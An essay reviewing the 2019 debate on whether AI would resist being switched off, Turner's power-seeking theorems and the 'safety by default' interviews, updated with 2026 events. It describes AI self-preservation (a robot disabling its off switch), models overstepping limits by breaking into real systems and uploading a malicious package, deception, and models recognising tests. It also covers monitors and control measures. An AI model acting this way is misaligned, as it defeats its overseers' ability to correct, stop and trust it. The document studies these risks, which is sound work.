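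Adding new terms to the objective later is a good plan if the machine lets people do it. But a machine that is good at pursuing its present objective has the same reason to stop them as the paperclip maximiser. The claim that specialists always win is doubtful for the second machine, whose job is to anticipate everything a general machine might try. Russell called the idea of such a machine "frankly terrifying". LeCun answered that these machines would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

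Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the example, a chance of just over 0.9% that attacking the human would keep the robot from getting its coffee is enough to deter it. Zador compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is valid but hardly the natural answer. He said an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch.

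This is a good objection to stories in which robots kill everyone, but it doesn't help people who want to keep control. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Retaliation also deters a robot less as the robot becomes more capable.

### The argument over Facebook's clicks

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. She agreed that alignment was still a research problem, but expected designers to work on it as part of building the machine. Russell said of building misaligned machines, "That's what we are doing, all the time." His examples included social media systems that maximise clicks and photo-labelling systems that minimise the total number of errors.

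LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because even capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very intelligent but reached billions of people. LeCun thought the story was unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared.

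Both LeCun and Russell seem partly right. The episode counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid people would choose a bad objective for a powerful system. But the correction worked, as Russell would expect with software too weak to resist it.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, mediated. He thought the main disagreement was over whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing it, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with human survival. Bengio also worried about something the others had hardly discussed, that a greedy or careless person could release a dangerous system even if safe designs exist.

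He also raised the possibility of an AI clever enough to defeat attempts to set its objective. LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to judge another's output. Bengio replied that these judges tend to be biased, and that training against a fixed one does not work. This is a serious problem for the proposal because a capable system would search for the cases its judge gets wrong.

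When LeCun said that existential threats to humanity have to be "explicitly designed as such", Russell brought up climate change. He argued that nobody created corporations to threaten humanity, but fossil-fuel companies pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. LeCun saw this as a problem of law and economics rather than AI. He expected machines to be much easier to control than companies, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.

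LeCun ended with a list of points on which he thought they might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- People must therefore be able to update objectives.
- They must do so whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as one educates a child.

He thought the remaining disagreement was about how likely people are to accidentally build a system that has enough power to threaten everyone and a bad objective they somehow cannot change. This is a large concession to Russell, whose proposal is also a way of keeping objectives open to correction. Bengio's last comment gives a reason people might fail to correct a bad objective. As agents become more powerful, they exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and each flaw does more damage, so people have less time to react.

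### Turner's definition of power

Alexander Turner, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove instrumental convergence when the debate broke out, but his proofs weren't ready. He published them in December 2019 as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, with an accompanying post.

Turner defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure it, he imagines giving an agent a random goal and asks how well the agent could do from a given state s, on average over all the goals:

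POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V(s, γ) − m)

Here V(s, γ) is the average, over the goals, of the best discounted total reward available from s. Turner subtracts m, the average reward of a single state, because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The fraction at the front turns the total into a kind of average per step, so it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can go either to end state A, where it stays forever, or to a junction, where it can choose end state B or C. Every state has a random reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At A the agent has no choices left, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. At the junction its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n end states to choose from, its power would be n/(n + 1).

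Turner's other quantity is the probability that an action is optimal when we don't know the agent's goal. A farsighted agent will spend nearly all its time in an end state, so it heads for the best of A, B and C. Each is equally likely to be the best, so going to the junction is optimal with probability 2/3. An agent that cares only about the next step compares A with the junction itself, which makes the probability 1/2.

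If A stands for being shut down and there are 99 other end states, a farsighted agent prefers shutdown for only one goal in a hundred. Turner found the same pattern in noughts and crosses, with a random reward for each final board instead of a reward for winning. In one position, the only move that kept the game going was optimal for 50% of goals, while each move that ended it was optimal for 10%.

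An option adds less power if the agent has to wait for it, because waiting leaves the agent with less control over the near future. Turner compares a state that offers three end states after a one-step wait with a state that offers two immediately. The first state gives the agent more power only if γ is above 2/3.

Ideal agents do not always head for the most powerful state. Shah's summary in #78 gives the example of a school leaver who can go straight to college or take a gap year first. The gap year keeps open all the careers that need college and a few that don't. Suppose there are three careers and two need college. For a farsighted student, the gap year has a power of 3/4 and college has a power of 2/3. But a student who already knows which career they want gains nothing by keeping the others open, and will go straight to college if that career is one of the two that need it.

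Turner missed this at first. His post claimed that seeking power is "provably" instrumentally convergent, until Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, found a mistake in how he had interpreted one theorem. As he explained in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, the theorem related the probability that a set of paths is optimal to the power those paths contribute. Calculating that power already requires knowing the probability, so the result was partly circular. The proofs were sound, but they did not support the general claim, and the post is now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

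The revised post includes a case where most goals favour the less powerful option. In this case, high rewards are more common than low ones, and a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.12) can either enter a dead end at once or take a path that later offers a choice. The post puts the share of goals that favour the dead end at about 91%, but its formula gives only about 51%, so the exception is narrow.

The conference version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), relies on symmetry instead. If an agent's goal makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another end state makes the agent prefer that other state. Since there are usually many states to swap with and only one shutdown state, the agent does better by staying on under most versions of the goal.

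### From ideal agents to trained ones

Turner later judged the Facebook debate badly confused. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and our beliefs about the agent's objective. This is a little unfair to Zador, whose claim that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios was about that kind of probability.

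He became much more critical of his own work. In May 2023 he added a note to the post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems describe an agent that perfectly maximises whatever reward function it receives. In real training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network, and the network may not learn to pursue reward at all. Turner's later work moved away from perfectly optimal agents for this reason.

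LeCun also said in 2019 that existing AI systems were trained in advance and then did their task "with no regards to the objective", so they could not spontaneously depart from their original behaviour. That is only partly reassuring, since a system can ignore its training objective and still pursue something else, as the key-collecting agent in #67 did.

Shah's opinion in #78 has held up well. He liked the definitions but expected complications from the choice of goals to average over, the structure of the environment, and the fact that real AI systems are not optimal. He thought the results could still provide useful intuition.

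John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in a review of the post that an MDP treats the whole world as one indivisible state, which makes it hard to represent resources or several agents competing for them. Turner agreed. This gap is important because the fear is that machines will take power away from people, and an agent can gain options without anyone else losing them. Turner also listed as limitations that the results do not show that power-seeking harms others or that it would be hard to discourage.

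One could even present the theorems as good news for a while, since an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to avoid irreversible changes. But the agent keeps its options open so that it can eventually use one, and that option may be irreversible.

### What two philosophers made of it

Tarsney asked what is true in the claim without assuming rewards that add up over time. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that allows everything another option allows and more. Survival fits this fairly well, since a dead agent can only do nothing and a living one can do that or something else.

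The trouble is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely. With ten possible outcomes, the figures are as follows:

| | Rule out one outcome; the other nine are equally likely | Raise one outcome to 25%; the other nine share the rest equally |
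|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 0.92 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome and the second wants a better chance of the best one. We can't say which option an agent would choose without knowing which kind we have built.

Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with nearly any goal. The claim may be of little use in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky. This supports Zador's point about retaliation, but only while people or other machines are strong enough to retaliate. Tarsney also notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

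David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes between power being useful for an agent's goal and the agent pursuing power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI agents would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems show this.

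His best objection to the theorems is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, Turner's reasoning implies that most goals favour going there, which would make the problem of control absurdly easy to solve. If a sensible agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

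This seems right, and it applies to any argument that treats all goals as equally likely. The goals that matter are the ones training actually produces. Thorstad expects fairly good training to produce fairly good values, and compares an AI to a person who could not easily have grown up to value robbing old ladies. He also reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's account of what it would do is weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a long task with real incentives.

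Thorstad's objections also do little to weaken Russell's coffee robot example. The example requires only that the robot gains slightly by disabling its off switch and that its designers forgot to penalise this, not that the robot wants to rule the world.

### Should machines have goals at all?

By 2026 Bengio was working on a way to avoid the problem. In 2019 he had liked Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about its objective and acts cautiously. ChatGPT's release in 2022 made him much more worried, and for a time he had no idea how to fix the problem. He told Fortune (2026) that his work at LawZero, an organisation he founded, had made him "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

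His proposal, Scientist AI, is to train a system that makes predictions but has no goals, much as the laws of physics can be used to predict an outcome without favouring one. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he describes labelling the training data so that verified facts look different from things people have merely claimed. This is meant to let users ask the system whether something is true, rather than what a person would say about it. The coffee argument would not apply to such a system, because it has no goal to pursue. The argument would apply again if someone used the predictions to run an agent, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents.

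LeCun still wants machines to have objectives. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he expects them to have a form of morality one day and thinks their alignment will depend on how people define their goals and guardrails, which is close to his answer in 2019. Bengio noted in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* (2026) that researchers testing AI models have since seen more cases of self-preservation as the models have become better at reasoning and planning.

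## Why did some researchers expect AI to be safe by default?

LeCun thought engineers would correct a machine's bad objective once they saw its bad effects. Some people who worked on AI safety full time held a more careful version of this hope. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed several of them to explore arguments that AI would be "safe by default" (*Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, 2020). The phrase means that ordinary AI research will probably solve the main safety problems without special effort from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future.

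These researchers' central prediction was that AI would fail in small ways before it failed in disastrous ones, and that developers would learn from the small failures. By late 2026, the prediction that small failures would come first had largely come true, but it is much less certain that developers have learned from them.

### The four interviewees

*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) explains that AI Impacts looked for prominent researchers who were "relatively optimistic" about advanced AI. Issue #80, from 2 January 2020, covered four of them, including Shah himself. The other three were Adam Gleave, a PhD student at CHAI; Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and had recently graduated from Berkeley's theory group; and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI for over a decade. AI Impacts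 also interviewed Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, but Shah did not include him in #80.

These interviews are worth reading for the reasons people gave, but they don't show how common optimism was, because AI Impacts chose the people for being optimistic. The four opinions are also not independent. Shah worked at the same centre as Gleave, thought his own views were closest to Christiano's, and wrote the newsletter's summary of his own interview.

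### Shah's argument

Shah spoke to AI Impacts on 6 August 2019, and the transcript appeared on 31 October. When the interviewers asked how likely things were to go well without extra safety work, he said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he complained that this felt overconfident. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually large.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah's estimate covers only the chance that AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", that is, by pursuing goals of its own that conflict with ours. He was imagining a world in which the AI safety field vanished but its past work and conscientious AI researchers remained. He later said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%.

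Shah's main reason was that AI would improve gradually, though perhaps quickly in calendar time. A system twice as capable as a person would come before one three times as capable, so AI's early failures would be ones that people could survive. He expected researchers to fix the causes of these failures and gave fairness as an example. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, much research on the problem followed. Developers kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was correct because the benefits outweighed the harm.

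If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he trusted this number even less than the others. Taken literally, this number and his 10% estimate of the overall risk imply that the chance of such a jump was at most one in seven, even if gradual progress carried no risk. Shah later said he should perhaps add five percentage points to his overall estimate to allow for sudden jumps.

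Shah also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they improved. A network that only has to label a narrow set of pictures can rely on strange shortcuts, so researchers might find a detector for "lemon tennis balls" inside it. A system that has to deal with the whole world needs concepts that work nearly everywhere, and Shah thought these would resemble our concepts of objects, causes, wants and deception. Researchers might then find a part of the network that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive another. He expected much more intelligent systems to develop alien concepts eventually, but he hoped to have help by then from systems about ten times as intelligent as people.

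A fellow researcher pointed out that an honest system also needs the concept of deception to understand people, so finding the concept inside a network would not show whether the network was planning to deceive anyone. Shah agreed. He had no strong argument for this part of his case and called it an intuition.

Shah's other reason was that he doubted the usual arguments for danger. Many of them assume that an AI consists of an objective plus a general intelligence that can pursue any objective, so the wrong objective leads to disaster. Shah thought trained networks looked more like a bundle of habits that had tended to earn reward. He compared them to people, who only "kind of sort of" pursue the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts and can be talked into new goals.

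As Shah admitted, this weakens an argument for danger but gives little reason to expect safety. It may even make things worse. Engineers could replace a wrong objective if it were a separate part of the AI, but a bundle of habits may have no single part to replace.

Shah's optimism did not depend on AI being far away. He gave about a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do, would arrive within two decades. He gave a 30–40% chance that it would arrive in that time using essentially current techniques. If it did, he was 70% confident it would be a mesa-optimiser, a system with its own search process. So he saw roughly a one-in-four chance of the kind of system that worried researchers most.

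Shah used noughts and crosses to explain why training might produce a program that itself searches. Suppose a computer searches through many possible programs for one that plays well. At first it finds programs with simple rules, such as taking the centre square or blocking two in a row. Eventually it may find one that does its own search, playing out every possible continuation and picking a move that cannot lose. He thought ordinary training was so slow and simple that it would need to find a program like this to match human learning.

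Shah also thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first. If an AI ignored how people would react, they would notice what it was doing and switch it off. He would be very surprised if an AI succeeded in a fatal deception before people had caught any earlier system attempting a smaller one. He allowed for one route to extinction without deception, in which people slowly hand the economy over to AI systems until people have little say in it.

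### Christiano, Gleave and Hanson

Christiano started from the fact that people will try to build AI that does what they want, then asked how strong the arguments were that they would fail. He thought there were several ways to avoid disaster. The problem might not exist, moderate effort might solve it, or everyone might agree not to build dangerous systems. If each of the three had a 50% chance of failing and they were independent, all three would fail one time in eight. They probably aren't independent, since moderate effort is less likely to solve a harder problem. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that concerted work could halve that loss. He didn't think the lack of solutions in 2019 was strong evidence that the problem was hard, because well-defined problems usually turn out to be either solvable or provably impossible. Bergal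 (2019) reported his time limit for solving them as 100 years, while Shah reported it as 10, which is a big difference if AGI may be two decades away.

Another of Christiano's arguments drew more criticism. He said that few things can reduce the future's expected value by 10%, because otherwise there would be little value left. A hundred such threats would leave only about 1/38,000 of it. One reader of #80 compared this to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the remaining expected value comes from the cases where there happens to be a net, but you are still very likely to hit the ground. This objection seems right, since Christiano's argument is a reason to act as if the world can be saved rather than evidence that it is safe.

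In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave described three possibilities. He gave about a 10% chance to the view he associated with MIRI, that any AI not designed from mathematical principles will be unsafe, and thought that in that case probably nothing could be done. He gave a 20–30% chance that the problem would solve itself unless people were completely careless, and the rest to a middle range where safety work might matter. His main reason for optimism, with 40% of the weight, was that the usual arguments for AI risk were long chains of reasoning with little evidence behind them. He argued that an AI would have to outwit all of humanity, starting without money or legal rights. Most of the remaining weight went to his expectation that AI researchers would work on safety of their own accord, especially as the problems came closer. He criticised the field, though, for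 chasing "flashy results" over reliable engineering. He also thought AGI was only 10–20% likely to come from small variations on existing methods.

Robin Hanson was optimistic mostly because he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that progress is not very "lumpy", meaning that it comes from many small improvements and only a few large ones. If AGI depends on one big discovery that is equally likely in any year, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of AGI within two decades is almost 10%. If it needs thousands of small steps, with the same average wait, the date might vary by only a tenth or so, and the chance is close to zero. He compared working on AI risk in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. He thought about 100 researchers would be enough, and that the many thousands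 of "fans" predicting disaster could teach the public to ignore a real warning later, much as enthusiasts had done for space colonisation.

### Where the four agreed

Shah found that the four interviewees agreed on three points. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in progress unlikely. They expected the problem to become easier to work on as people learned more about powerful AI. They also expected machine learning researchers to try to fix it once the evidence was stronger.

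Their numbers are much harder to compare.

| | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | About 10% | Extinction caused by AI working against people, without extra effort from longtermists |
| Christiano | About 10% | Loss in the expected value of the future |
| Gleave | 60–70% | Chance that advanced AI poses a significant risk of harm without extra safety work |
| Hanson | None | When asked, he talked about false alarms |

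Gleave's estimate of 60–70% is surprisingly high for someone in a collection of optimists, and it does not appear in #80. He may have meant the chance that a serious risk would exist rather than the chance of disaster. He thought safety work would typically reduce the figure to 30–40%, or to 10–20% at best.

Of the four, Hanson wanted most people to wait until there were concrete designs to examine, while the other three thought early work was valuable. Hanson said economists' research on employers and employees gives no reason to expect worse losses when the employee is smarter. Shah said the idea that such losses have a limit "seems crazy to me". He also rejected Christiano's comparison with well-defined problems, because nobody could state the alignment problem without vague terms like "trying". Shah was less worried than Gleave about how to get information on what people want, and more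 worried about how to make a system try to do it.

Much of this optimism depends on how institutions behave. Bergal observed that economists or sociologists might be better than safety researchers at judging whether companies will stop and repair a broken system.

### Objections and Shah's replies

Readers of #80 doubted that developers would fix the real problem. One described image-generating networks that made beautiful pictures but never produced some kinds of image. Researchers had moved away from the measure that exposed this failure, and many of their later fixes looked like hacks. Shah replied that people tolerate such faults when little depends on them, and that someone who wants a few good pictures may not need variety. He asked for cases where a superficial fix had caused real damage. He did not think anyone would hide or ignore overwhelming evidence that any AI above a certain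 size would kill everyone.

That answer is fair for a danger everybody can see, but it is weaker when a repair removes the visible symptom, because the evidence of the danger then disappears too. The researcher who had questioned Shah about deception thought people would notice early deceptions but might wrongly believe they had fixed them. Shah answered that a few failures would teach developers to expect others, and that shareholders, governments and colleagues would restrain a reckless manager. He accepted that the scenario could still happen.

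Another reader objected that trying things in a laboratory until one works is fine only if the AI is not clever enough to recognise the test and behave well until release. Shah's defenders replied that this assumed a sudden jump in ability. But an AI could also learn to recognise tests gradually.

In a longer exchange, Shah and a reader discussed whether gradual progress was a safe assumption. The reader imagined a company spending $1 billion on an automated search for better network designs and finding AGI in a single run. Shah asked why earlier, cheaper searches would not have found something almost as good. If each design's quality were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n designs would score n/(n + 1) on average, so going from 100 designs to 1,000 would raise the best score only from 0.990 to 0.999. The reader answered that AGI designs might be extremely rare, so that ten times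 the search would give about ten times the chance of finding one. Shah thought that near-AGI designs would be less rare and would turn up first. Shah's view is plausible, but a small improvement in design could still make a large difference to what a system can do.

The objection about competition moved Shah most. He had argued that racing makes little sense when extinction would kill the winner too. An example shows what his argument depends on. Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a company and extinction is worth 0. Two careful companies each have a 50% chance of coming first. One could raise its chance to 60% by cutting corners, but this would add a 5% risk of extinction.

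| | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|
| Second place is worth 80 | 90 | 87.4 |
| The same, but the company thinks the added risk is only 1% | 90 | 91.1 |
| Second place is worth nothing | 50 | 57 |

Caution is the better choice only in the first row. Shah knew this and had said he would worry more if companies disagreed about the danger or if the winner stood to gain a decisive advantage. Within days of issue #80, he wrote that talking to AI governance researchers had made him less optimistic about races, although he was still broadly optimistic.

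Some readers thought the title of #80, which referred to solving "AI risk", was too broad. Shah's 90% did not cover deliberate misuse, a future dominated by a small group's values, or AI that gradually corrupts what people care about. He replied that most people took "AI risk" to mean machines pursuing the wrong goals. He was optimistic about the other dangers too, but expected society to deal with them by means other than technical research.

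### The predictions in 2026

Smaller failures did come first. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

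This is close to what Shah expected. The failures were serious but survivable, and the company examined the models' behaviour as well as its own mistake. Christiano had said that he would become more worried if an AI made a small "treacherous turn", behaving well until it had a chance to do otherwise. The four incidents do not fit that description, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped that autumn is a better example of people catching deception early.

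Whether developers fix the causes is harder to judge. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

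The pause supports Shah's view that a warning can make a leading company slow down, though eleven days is a small sacrifice. Most of the new measures limit the damage a model can do, which would be useful whatever caused the problem. They do not by themselves give a model better goals, and critics of the 2019 argument were worried about the difference between limiting damage and improving goals.

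Shah's prediction about understanding has held up less well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a network's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools. This success gives some support to Shah's idea that networks would develop concepts people can recognise, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

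The worry about tests has become more pressing. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual, but developers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test is representative of its behaviour elsewhere. This matters because Shah's argument depends on developers seeing failures while they are still small.

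Hanson has remained an optimist. Hanania reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1%. Hanson's forecast that human-level AI is at least a century away looks much worse than it did in 2019, since general-purpose models can now break into real computer systems.

In 2019, Gleave wondered whether safety researchers should spend time building up their field. He now runs FAR.AI, which does this as well as research and policy work. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, he discussed how to train less deceptive models, the limits of interpretability, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control to AI little by little. Shah had mentioned this danger to AI Impacts, but his 90% estimate did not cover it.
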